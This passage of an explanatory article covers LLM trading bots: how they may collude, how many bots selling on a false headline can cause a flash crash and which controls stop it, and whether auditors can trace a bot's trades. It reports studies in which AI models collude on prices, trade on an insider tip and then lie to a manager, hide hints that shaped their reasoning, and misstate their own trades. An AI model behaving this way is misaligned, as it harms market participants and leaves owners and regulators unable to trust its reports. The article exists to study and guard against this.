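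Dou and colleagues call this route "artificial stupidity", and it works even in the noisy markets where punishment fails. (Whether collusion that nobody intended is unlawful is a separate question.)

Either route makes prices less informative, meaning that they reflect less of what the best-informed traders know. In the example, competition closes two-thirds of the gap between the price and the share's true value, but collusion closes only half. An ordinary investor who sold while the bots were colluding would get $105 for a share worth $110. With ten competing bots, the price would reach about $109, so collusion would do more damage in a market with many informed traders. Dou and colleagues also found that collusion can make markets less liquid.

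### Would collusion survive in a real market?

One reason for doubt is that new bots can enter real markets. Suppose a third bot discovers what the share is worth while the other two are each buying 250. Its best choice is to buy 250 as well, which raises the price to $107.50 and halves the others' profits to $625 each. They could fight the newcomer or learn to split the profit with it, but if the share is popular, another bot will soon enter.

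Real markets also change while a program is learning. At one decision per trading day, the 500,000 rounds in the fund experiment would take almost 2,000 years. At one decision per second, they would take about 21 trading days. A fast trading program could do that, but conditions could still change in that time. However, firms can train programs in simulated markets before using them to trade real money. If several firms use similar simulations, their programs could have the same bias before they trade with one another.

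Noise is a weaker objection because, although it makes punishment harder, it also causes the bad luck that discourages large orders. Differences between bots may be a better safeguard. In the fund experiment without default risk, giving the Q-learning bots slightly different estimates stopped them from all acting alike when the fund was neither very weak nor very strong.

Small investors' bots are unlikely to collude in this way in widely traded shares. An account with $1,700 can't noticeably move the price, so it gains nothing by holding back. Its owner is more likely to lose from collusion between professional firms' programs than to profit from taking part.

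Most of the evidence on LLM bots comes from selling goods, not from investing. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that LLM bots learned to collude when they repeatedly set prices against one another. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) is closer to share trading, because buyers and sellers both post prices in a double auction, as they do on a stock exchange. Seller bots in that study colluded more when they could message one another. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that collusion between AI agents is easily disrupted.

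A more direct test would put LLM bots in the market that Dou and colleagues simulated and let them trade until their orders settled. Researchers could then make one bot place larger orders and watch the rest. If the others traded more aggressively for a few rounds and then returned to small orders, they would probably be punishing it. If they kept placing small orders throughout, they might just be cautious, and a newcomer could take much of their profit.

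## When similar selling becomes a crash, and what stops it

Bots can inflate a price over many rounds of trading, but they could bring one down in minutes, as conventional trading programs did in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. A simulation published this September suggests that a few hundred LLM bots could cause a similar crash in a thinly traded share, and that fairly simple software would prevent it.

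### The flash crash of 2010

US share indices had already fallen by more than 4% on May 6, 2010, amid Greece's debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts that tracked the S&P 500, according to the official account, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), quoted in Mother Jones (2010). The contracts were worth over $4 billion.

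WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the firm sold them using an algorithm that set sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The firm could instead have sold them as a single block or had a trader manage the sale.

Trading volume can be a poor guide to how much selling a market can absorb. Suppose the algorithm sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, so it sells 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 traded. If nervous traders then pass the same contracts back and forth, volume might triple. The algorithm would sell 2,700 a minute, even though nobody new wants to own the contracts. A person watching the price would probably sell more slowly.

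Sellers were already struggling to find buyers by mid-afternoon, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a commissioner at the US futures regulator, the CFTC. The fall also spread from futures to shares through arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price gaps between related markets. When futures became cheap, arbitrageurs could buy them and sell the matching shares.

Share indices dropped another 5–6% in minutes, and many individual shares fell much further, according to the official summary reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). At about 2:45 p.m., software at the futures exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices soon recovered.

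FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* describes a firm that did nothing but sell until 2:51 p.m. If this was the same firm, it was still selling during the recovery, so its orders alone can't explain the crash. The shortage of buyers was at least as important.

### How three language models react to bad news

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Mengxiao Wang and Nitesh Saxena tested whether LLM bots could cause or worsen such a crash. They first measured how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash traded in 108 market snapshots. In each, the model had 300 shares in Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil and could buy, sell or hold.

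Each snapshot showed one of nine price changes over the past five minutes, from a 6% fall to a 6% rise. The model either had just bought the shares or was down 3% on them. Half of the snapshots included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. Each model responded to every snapshot three times.

| Model | With the headline | With no headline |
|---|---|---|
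| GPT-5.6 Luna | Sold in 77% of cases | Never traded |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Always sold | Sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if already down 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Always sold | Bought in up to 67% of cases after a fall if it had just bought, but sold in up to 33% if already down 3% |

When the models sold on the headline, they sold all or nearly all 300 shares. A cautious person might have sold a third and waited for more news. When Wang and Saxena replaced the headline with news of a lower profit forecast or the chief executive's resignation, DeepSeek still sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20.

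However, the test gave the models no way to check the report. A retail bot with access to several news feeds could look for confirmation before acting, either on its owner's instructions or unprompted.

### From one decision to a crash

Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in one share with a fundamental value of $100. Besides the bots, the market contained value traders, who bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100 and sold when it was above. In calm conditions, a net sale of 1,000 shares lowered the price by 40 cents. This impact could grow fivefold as the market became more volatile, much as buyers became scarce in 2010.

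These settings give a rough way to predict a fall. If someone sells 200 shares a second, the price drops until the value traders buy 200 a second, which happens when it is $2.50 too low. In general:

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80

In one test, an outside investor sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, and the price fell by 2.6%. In another, modelled on 2010, the investor sold 220,000 shares over five minutes, or 733 a second. The formula gives $9.17 for that rate, and the price fell by 9.2%.

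Each bot started with 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, though not all at once. The bots bought or sold as often as the real model had in similar snapshots. In a third test, a false headline reached about 93% of them. With 400 DeepSeek bots, about 373 therefore sold 112,000 shares within four minutes, or 467 a second.

For that rate, the formula gives a fall of $5.80, but the average fall was 9.6%. The formula assumes smooth selling, whereas each bot sold 300 shares at once. When several of these orders arrived close together, the value traders couldn't absorb one before the next pushed the price lower. The bots sold slightly fewer shares than the outside investor had in the first test, but the price fell almost four times as far.

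Wang and Saxena counted any fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. After the headline, a crash occurred in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek bots, 30% with 150, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300 or more. The other two models produced similar results.

In one run with 400 bots, the price fell to about $91 and then recovered within minutes as the value traders bought. The bots' owners lost money because they had sold most of their shares for at least 5% less than the shares were worth.

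Bots can also worsen a fall that begins elsewhere. The table shows the average of the deepest falls in 50 runs.

| Cause of the fall | No bots | 400 Luna bots | 400 Gemini bots | 400 DeepSeek bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| Outside investor sells 120,000 shares | 2.6% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| Crash on the scale of 2010 | 9.2% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

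Luna sold on news but ignored price changes, so its bots could start a crash but not deepen one. DeepSeek's bots tended to sell once they were losing money, which lowered the price and pushed other bots into losses. A regulator that tested models only on falling prices would conclude that Luna was harmless.

When the DeepSeek bots made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the 2010-sized crash deepened to 35.9%, because the market had less time to absorb one wave of sales before the next.

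### What stopped the crashes

Wang and Saxena tried several ways to stop the bots from causing or worsening a crash. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek bots.

| Control | False headline | Outside investor sells 120,000 shares | Crash on the scale of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Rule-based halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
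| Second news source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Rule-based halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The rule-based halt freezes the bots' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp drop within one minute. It doesn't call the model, so it acts long before most bots finish their four-minute cycle. It can't prevent the 9.2% fall, because it doesn't stop the outside seller.

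The disadvantage is false alarms. The halt triggers when the price drops by three times its typical one-minute movement in a calm market. In this simulation that is probably around 20 cents, a drop that two bots could cause by selling their shares in the same minute. In a calm hour, the halt stopped DeepSeek's bots 0.6 times on average and Gemini's 2.4 times, because Gemini's bots traded more. If each halt lasted the full ten minutes, Gemini's owners would lose 24 minutes of trading an hour. Requiring a larger drop reduced this to 15 minutes and still prevented most of the damage.

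The hard limits stop a bot from holding more than 300 shares, or from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position ($900 on a $30,000 position). A bot that has stopped trading keeps its shares, so it can't add to the fall. This works well against a gradual decline, but after the headline many bots sell before they have lost anything. The market still crashed in 6% of the runs with the headline.

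A stop-loss order, which many investors use for protection, can cause a crash. It also acts after a set loss, but it sells the shares instead of stopping the bot, so one bot's sale can trigger the next. With a 3% trigger, stop-losses turned 400 of 450 shocks into collapses in which the share lost more than half its price. In the other 50, the price probably never fell by 3%. The rule-based halt didn't help, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it.

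The collapses were so large partly because of how the simulation was set up. If 400 bots sold 120,000 shares at the same instant, the price would fall by $48 even with the price impact set for a calm market. Real owners buy at different prices and choose different triggers, and exchanges limit sudden falls. But the underlying problem is the same as with portfolio insurance in 1987, when a strategy that was prudent for a single fund became dangerous because many funds used it.

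Requiring confirmation from a second news source stopped all the bots from acting on the false headline, because no other source had confirmed it. This check made no difference when the bots were reacting to prices. When it failed for half of 400 bots, as it might if one outlet copied another, the market crashed in 88% of runs. Adding the halt and hard limits prevented these crashes.

A bot can't just check whether the source is reputable either. Wang and Saxena replayed real hoaxes that had spread through a hacked news account and a press-release service, among other channels. Luna usually waited for confirmation of two of them but sold on a third. (Models may also recognise a famous hoax from their training data, which wouldn't help with a new one.)

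The fifth control was Limit Up-Limit Down, a system US exchanges use for individual shares. For large companies, it keeps the price within 5% of its average over the last five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. In 300 runs with the false headline and 200 or 400 bots, this pause never happened.

It is designed for sudden jumps, and the bots' selling was too gradual to trigger it. Suppose the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. Its five-minute average is then $96.80, and the lower limit is $91.96, just below the current price. The limit would have stopped a one-second fall from $100 to $92 at about $95.

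In the 2010-sized crash, trading paused twice per run on average. But the bots' orders queued during the pauses and went through when trading resumed, so the bots still deepened the fall.

Halts could harm owners by trapping them in a share that really is losing value. Wang and Saxena tested this by cutting the share's fundamental value by 8%. Without controls, 400 bots pushed the price about 10% below the new value, which left their owners 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the halt and hard limits, the price settled almost exactly at the new value.

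This suggests that owners as a group benefit from halts. But each owner would still prefer that everyone else's bot stop while hers sells first, near $100. Brokers therefore can't expect customers to opt in to a halt, and would need to apply it to every bot.

### Would it happen in a real market?

The simulation covers one thinly traded share. Wang and Saxena found that the number of bots needed for a crash grows roughly in proportion to the market's depth, or how much trading it can absorb. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 bots caused a crash in every run. They point out that that number is only about 1% of Robinhood's bot accounts.

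That comparison greatly overstates how close the danger is. Each simulated bot held $30,000 of shares, while the average bot account at Robinhood holds less than $1,700. To match those 1,500 bots, Robinhood's bots would have to put about 18% of their combined savings into one company's shares and then sell them all within four minutes. Smaller orders would also arrive more smoothly, making the fall shallower. For now, such a crash is much more plausible in a small company's shares than in Microsoft's.

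The results also depend on how similar the bots are. The table shows how often the false headline caused a crash when Wang and Saxena changed one setting at a time.

| Change | 200 DeepSeek bots | 400 DeepSeek bots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% |
| Headline reaches only half of the bots | 0% | 100% |
| Bots use five different investing styles | 4% | 100% |
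| Bots use three different models | 92% | 100% |
| Each bot decides every 1 to 10 minutes, on its own clock | 0% | 13% |

Giving the bots different clocks helped most, because it spread the same sales over a longer period. This may be the most realistic row, since some real owners' bots run overnight and others check prices every few minutes. Many owners might well ask for a report at the opening bell, though. Different clocks also only raised the number of bots needed to cause a crash, and even then 600 bots crashed the market in 97% of runs.

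Mixing models barely helped, since all three usually sold on the headline. The drawback of mixing investing styles was that some bots now followed trends, so even Luna's bots sold as the price fell and deepened the 2010-sized crash to 12.7%.

The simulation may understate the danger because its value traders always know what the share is worth and keep buying whenever the price is below that. In 2010, buyers became scarce just when they were needed.

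### What the rules already require

Wang and Saxena note that regulators already require some controls for conventional algorithmic trading. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The EU's RTS 6, a set of technical standards, requires algorithmic traders to check orders before sending them and to have a kill switch that can cancel any or all of their unfilled orders.

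These rules would help when a single bot goes wrong. If a bot with $1,700 tried to buy $1 million of shares, the broker's software should reject the order. But when many bots sell after a false headline, each is only selling shares its owner already has, so every order could pass a credit check even if together they crashed the market.

A kill switch could stop them if someone used it in time. In the simulation, the fall took only a few minutes. A compliance officer who needed ten minutes to decide would be too late, so the switch has to trigger automatically. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out unintended orders for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $400 million, although Rule 15c3-5 was already in force.

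Owners who build their own bots from published research may have even less protection. None of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena examined described a halt that works without waiting for the language model. Seven came with code, none of which enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. Brokers could add these controls to their own software, whichever bot a customer connects. Robinhood already caps the size of each trade, but that wouldn't stop thousands of small sales.

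### Stopping trading across the market

In June, Breeden asked whether markets needed something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". Seers (2026) describes her speech as a change of position, after the Bank of England had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough.

US exchanges already stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, except near the end of the trading day. A kill switch for faulty AI would be harder to design, because someone would have to establish within minutes that the models were malfunctioning rather than reacting sensibly to bad news. To stop only the bots, regulators would also need to know which orders came from them. Business Quarter reports that financial firms will need to establish which system started a transaction and whom it represented, so regulators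 can't yet count on having this information.

A halt can also speed up the selling it is meant to stop, because investors who expect one may rush to sell first. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early twice in the first four days, and the authorities then suspended the rule. Bad news was also driving prices down, so the rule wasn't necessarily to blame. But bots that knew of such a threshold might sell just before the price reached it.

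The economists Giovanni Cespa and Thierry Foucault object that halts triggered by prices won't prevent another rapid crash, because trouble in one market spreads to others, according to WatersTechnology's *Cass Questions Circuit Breakers in New Study*. Traders in one market use prices in another to judge what their own assets are worth. If buyers and sellers leave the second market, its prices become less informative, and traders in the first may withdraw too. Cespa and Foucault therefore want "liquidity breakers" alongside the existing price-based halts. These might pause trading when there are too few buyers, even if the price has barely moved. In 2010, a liquidity breaker could have paused trading before the steepest part of the fall.

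A market-wide halt also stops investors who would have bought. Value traders ended the simulated crashes by buying cheap shares, which they can't do while the market is closed. A halt that applies only to bots lets value traders keep buying. The simulation therefore supports automatic halts at brokers much more strongly than closing whole markets. But it included only one share, so it can't show whether a market-wide halt would be useful if a crash were spreading from one share to others.

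### Project Logos

*Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which LLM bots act as portfolio managers. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building it with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The researchers will compare the bots with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make the bots' decisions more or less alike.

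The project's poster, BIS's *Project Logos*, adds the aims of studying whether bots amplify shocks when markets are under stress and testing interventions that might change their behaviour. Breeden said such work could also explore whether bots' goals could include public aims, such as market stability, as well as their owners' returns. Owners might object, however, if a bot held on to their falling shares to help stabilise the market.

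The BIS listed the project as ongoing in June, and in late November Business Quarter reported that the Bank of England was still using it to examine autonomous trading. The BIS plans to produce a working prototype and a report. Because the project studies how managers divide money among investments, it may show more about whether bots crowd into the same assets than about whether they would all sell within four minutes. If the project added a false headline, bots on different clocks and a broker's automatic halt, central banks could check Wang and Saxena's main results in a market they had built themselves.

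## Can anyone establish why a bot traded?

Suppose a bot sells all 14 of its owner's shares in an airline one morning, just after a headline says that regulators may ground some of the company's planes. The shares recover by lunchtime, and she wants to know why the bot sold. She may want a record of what it read, which tools it used and what it ordered. She may want to know whether the headline caused the sale or the bot would have sold anyway. Or she may want to predict what it will do after the next similar headline.

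An auditor may have a complete record of a bot's trade, or be able to predict its next one, without knowing why it traded. Even a perfect record might list a bad headline among 40 items the bot read before selling, without showing which of them caused the sale. Someone who has watched the bot sell after 20 bad headlines in a row can predict the next sale without knowing how the bot reaches its decisions. FINRA warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents' multi-step reasoning can make outcomes "difficult to trace or explain". Good records help a lot with tracing a trade, but they aren't enough to explain it.

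### What a usable record holds

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says that investigators need logs of an agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. A usable record of a trade would contain six items.

| Item | What to keep | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The owner's exact words and the account's limits at the time | Owner and broker |
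| Model version | The exact version, its settings and the developer's standing instructions | AI company |
| Inputs | News, prices and notes on past trades, as the bot received them | Data suppliers and whoever runs the bot's software |
| Tool calls | Every request with its details, time and result, including failures | Broker and whoever runs the bot's software |
| Stated reasoning | The full text as well as any summary | AI company |
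| Order | Time, size, price and any rejection | Broker |

Nobody is likely to hold all six. With an outside bot, for example, the broker has no record of an article the bot read elsewhere. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that the company deploying an agent and the company providing a tool can both keep logs, which help answer different questions. An auditor then has to match the two sets of logs. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends tracking authentication tokens, the digital keys that identify whoever is using a tool, so that investigators can trace each request to an agent.

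A list of tool names isn't enough to establish why a bot traded, because "get news" could refer to the airline or to its rival. Logs can also record settings incorrectly. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports that the logs in one set of experiments listed Claude's temperature as zero, although the requests had left that setting out.

Missing entries are harder to notice than wrong ones. In *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), two small models worked through simple accounting cases in 48 runs. Khatchadourian then deleted either the first tool call or every tool call from the record of each run. The repeated runs still appeared to agree perfectly, because the same entries were missing from all of them. Checking each record for the tools its case required caught the deletion in only half of them. Comparing the records with a second log, made by the software that ran the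 tools, caught it in all 48. A broker could likewise compare its own log with the bot's.

The bot's own report of a trade can't replace these records. In *AStockArena*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models trade ten Chinese shares with simulated money between March and June 2026. They compared the models' reports with their orders, the changes in their accounts and the information available at the time. At 73% of the 1,070 points where a model traded, they found at least one error or one claim that the records couldn't confirm.

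Most gaps concerned evidence. For example, a model might justify a purchase by a company's growing revenue but overlook large losses in the same document. Deciding which facts a model should have mentioned takes some judgement, but checking its report against its trading account doesn't. Qwen3 235B's descriptions of its trades disagreed with its account at 25% of its trading points. Claude Opus 4.5 earned the highest return, 10.8%, yet had gaps at 68% of its trading points, so an owner can't infer from good returns that her bot's reports are reliable.

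### When the model runs somewhere else

A broker can't complete the record alone if the model runs on an AI company's servers. The company may withhold the full reasoning because competitors could use it to train their own models, or because it can contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) acknowledges these concerns and recommends giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and governments. AI companies have already shared raw reasoning with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. An auditor who handled complaints for thousands of owners might also qualify, though a single owner with 14 airline shares probably wouldn't.

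Even with full access, an auditor may be unable to reproduce a bot's decision. Developers sometimes let users set a seed, a number meant to make a model's random choices repeatable, but Khatchadourian warns that a seed doesn't guarantee identical behaviour. If a bot sells in 90% of runs, three reruns will all agree 73% of the time, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that it always makes the same choice. Eight reruns will all agree only 43% of the time.

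A model can also reach the same decision by different steps. In July 2026, Khatchadourian gave GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 100 invented cases about suspicious transactions and faulty financial data, three times each. On average, 94–95% of the runs reached the most common decision for their case, but only 45–52% used the same tools in the same order with the same requests and results. In one case, Claude searched past records in all three runs but worded one search differently. That search found nothing, while the other two found a note about 50 similar cases. All three runs reached the same decision. These weren't trading tasks, but an auditor who reran the airline decision and got another sale should be equally wary of assuming that the bot had used the same evidence.

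Once an AI company retires a model, outsiders without a copy can't rerun the decision. Testing its replacement is a poor substitute, because even the developer may not know what an update has changed. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that caused the model to flatter its users. OpenAI thought that several changes, each of which seemed beneficial, might together have produced this.

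AI companies could reduce this problem by keeping retired models available to auditors for a few years. A broker whose bots used a freely downloadable model could keep its own copy.

### Why a bot's reasons may not be the cause

Suppose the bot's stated reasoning for selling the airline is that fuel costs are rising and the company has too much debt. Both claims could be true without having affected the decision. Davies and Bearman describe three ways a model's reasoning text can mislead. The model may settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards. It may need to write the text to work out its answer, even though the words don't describe how it does so. Or it may encode its real reasoning in word choices that look ordinary.

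Researchers can test for the first of these by planting a cause and checking whether the model mentions it. Anthropic's tests in 2025 used multiple-choice questions, some with a hint such as a suggested answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, the hint had probably influenced it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints it used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training made models exploit hints more often, they disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

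Young ran similar tests on 12 models that anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1. Their disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and depended more on a model's training than on its size. These figures are approximate, since three ways of classifying the same answers produced rates up to 13 percentage points apart, but they suggest that low disclosure isn't inevitable.

Which text an auditor reads also matters. A keyword search found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. If this holds for investing bots, the short explanation in an owner's app could leave out an influence that appears in the full reasoning.

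In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer and co-authors (2023) had GPT-4 act as a trader in a simulation and gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. The model traded on the tip, then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. Its private working text discussed the tip, so a reader with access to that text could have discovered that the explanation was false.

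A decision can also contradict the reasoning that precedes it. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested this with poker, using a simulator that supplied a reference move for every decision. In about a third of the Claude Haiku errors that Wang could interpret, the model stated a rule, estimated the relevant numbers correctly and then reached a conclusion that broke it. Almost all of these errors were too cautious. A bot might similarly state that it should sell only after a 10% fall and then sell after 6%.

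Better models won't necessarily make it easier to establish why a bot traded. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its newest model had become harder to monitor.

### Running the decision again with one change

An auditor can learn more about the cause by rerunning the decision with one input changed. Suppose she has the complete record of the airline sale and access to the same model. She runs the decision 100 times with the original inputs, and the bot sells in 90 runs. Then she changes only the headline, replacing it with a dull one about the airline's new uniforms, and the bot sells in 35 of another 100 runs.

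The headline therefore raised the chance of a sale by about 55 percentage points. With 100 runs of each version, the margin of error is about 11 points, so luck is very unlikely to explain the difference. The bot might still have sold that morning without the headline, as it did in 35 of the 100 runs. But if these rates are accurate, at most 35 of the 90 sales would have happened anyway, so at least 55 (61%) depended on the headline.

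Running each version once would be much less useful, because in this example the bot would sell with the headline and not sell without it less than 60% of the time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) likewise argues that researchers testing models' explanations shouldn't treat a single run as definitive, because models' answers vary.

The bot's stated reasoning can help the auditor decide which inputs to change. If it mentions fuel costs, she can lower them and see whether the bot still sells. She could also ask the bot what would have reversed its decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether the changes that models proposed actually reversed their decisions. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points.

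*LiveTradeBench* (2025) used a language model to sort trading bots' explanations by whether they mentioned the bots' holdings, past prices or news. This describes what the bots wrote, not what moved them to trade. The paper also found that results got worse when the bots' decisions took effect late, which is better evidence that the decisions depended on current market information.

### The tweet with one name changed

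*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* gives a real example of this kind of test. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The US stock market lost $136 billion within minutes. Wang and Saxena showed Gemini 3.5 Flash the tweet in a range of market conditions, and it sold its shares in 28% of replays. When they changed "Barack Obama" to "the President", it sold in 96%.

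Gemini mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax in 98 of the 116 replies in which it didn't sell on the original tweet. Wang and Saxena conclude that it appeared to remember the event instead of judging the claim. Someone who tested only the original wording might have decided that Gemini was good at recognising false news.

But the name may instead have mattered because Obama left office in 2017, so a tweet about him being injured at the White House would be out of date in 2026. The replies that mention the hack make memory the more likely explanation. Replaying the tweet with the current president's name would help show which explanation is right.

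### What a replay can't show

A replay can miss a cause if either of two inputs would have been enough to trigger the trade. Suppose the airline's shares had already fallen 6% that morning, and the bot would have sold in response to either that fall or the headline. Removing just one of them would not prevent the sale, so an auditor who removes one input at a time may conclude that neither mattered. She would have to remove both to find out, and with 20 inputs there are 190 pairs to test.

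Changing an input may also make the bot request information that nobody saved. Without the headline, it might look up the airline's passenger numbers. Khatchadourian points out that a fixed list of saved responses can't handle this, so the auditor needs a rule for new requests. She could supply the figures that were available that morning, if she can find them. If she lets the bot fetch today's figures instead, the missing headline will no longer be the only change she has made.

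A successful replay can show that the headline made a sale more likely, but not how the model processed the headline, whether selling was sensible, or whether the sale matched what the owner meant by an ambiguous instruction.

### Predicting the next trade

A bot's explanations can help people predict its decisions, even though they may be poor evidence of what caused them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to decide cases such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted what each would decide in a similar case, first without its explanation and then with it. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, depending on the model. For comparison, raising accuracy from 80% to 85% would remove a quarter of the errors.

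But 5–15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. None of the tests involved trading, but a trading bot could mislead its owner in the same way by stating a sensible rule and applying it inconsistently.

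Wang and Saxena's replays provide a similar example. GPT-5.6 Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about the altered White House tweet and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon. In 307 of those replies, it wrote that the news needed confirmation. But it usually sold on the unsourced report of an accounting investigation, although an owner who had read those replies might have expected it to wait for confirmation.

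She would get a better forecast by testing the bot on a few dozen invented headlines, including some about individual companies, and counting how often it sold. The forecast would apply only to situations like those she tested, and she would need to repeat the test whenever the model changed.

### Comparing a bot with a human manager

If a human fund manager sells an airline's shares after reading a headline about the company, an auditor can't rerun her decision as if she hadn't seen the headline. The auditor has to rely on her emails, research notes, past trades and answers to questions. These establish what she knew and when, but often not what made her sell.

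Detailed records of people's behaviour don't necessarily show why they traded. *Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?* (2026) found that investors tended to research a share more intensively shortly before trading it, but the data couldn't establish whether the research led to the trade. Some may already have decided to buy and been looking for reassurance.

People can also be sincerely wrong about their reasons. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

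A human manager has some advantages over a bot as a witness, because she usually remembers something of the decision and can lose her job or be prosecuted for lying about it. If an owner asks a bot the next day why it sold the airline shares, the model works from the notes and logs it can read, and its answer may only be a plausible guess.

The cause of a bot's trade can therefore be easier to test than the cause of a person's, if someone has kept the model and its inputs. Robinhood's support staff can already compare an owner's instructions with what her bot did. If they could also rerun the airline sale without the headline, they could give her better evidence than the bot's own explanation.

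## Can anyone establish what the owner wanted?

Even if an auditor establishes why a bot traded, its owner may complain that she never wanted the trade. Judging her complaint requires comparing the trade with both her instructions and her intentions, which may differ. FINRA covers both when it warns that agents may exceed a user's "actual or intended scope and authority". Legality has to be judged separately, because an owner can break the law with a trade she wanted and clearly requested.

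### What "keep my money safe" allows

Suppose an owner puts $10,000 in her bot's account and writes, "Buy dips in chip stocks but keep my money safe." The table shows how three bots might interpret "safe", and what each would lose or gain if chip shares then fell 20% or rose 50%.

| What the bot takes "safe" to mean | Share of the account invested | 20% fall | 50% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep nearly everything in cash | 10% | −$200 | +$500 |
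| Balance shares and cash | 50% | −$1,000 | +$2,500 |
| Buy only large, profitable chip makers, without borrowing | 100% | −$2,000 | +$5,000 |

Each reading fits her words, and "dips" and "chip stocks" are vague too. A dip could be a fall of 2% or 10%, and chip stocks may or may not include companies that make chipmaking machines. If each of the three terms has three reasonable meanings, her sentence covers 27 different mandates.

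Asking the owner afterwards may not help. She will probably remember wanting only 10% at risk if the shares have fallen, and may remember wanting much more if they have risen. She may be sincere, because people tend to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

Evidence from before the outcome is more useful. Suppose the bot invested half the account in March and lost $400, and the owner read the notifications but changed nothing. She would struggle to argue in June that she had always meant it to invest 10%. If she never opened the notifications, her inaction proves very little about what she wanted.

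### Why no mandate covers every case

The owner could write a longer mandate, but it would still have gaps. Economists call an agreement that covers every situation a complete contingent contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that writing one is routinely impossible. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas for $200, due next Tuesday, leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

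Nobody can foresee every situation, and thinking through even the foreseeable ones takes time. Suppose the owner's wishes depend on just ten yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether she still has a job and whether the whole market is falling. These combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so at a minute each she would need about 17 hours to write down what the bot should do. Some instructions, such as "keep my money safe", are also hard to verify. If the bot puts everything into chip shares and they rise, the gain doesn't prove that her money was safe.

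Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns a reward only for moving boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human mover with an equivalent contract walks round the vase because she knows she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she broke it.

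An LLM bot should do better than that robot, since its training text describes much of law and custom. It would probably not put a "safe" account into options that expire on Friday. But it may fill a gap in its owner's instructions differently than she would, and she may not find out until she has lost money. A human broker who was unsure what a client meant by "safe" would have good reason to call her before investing.

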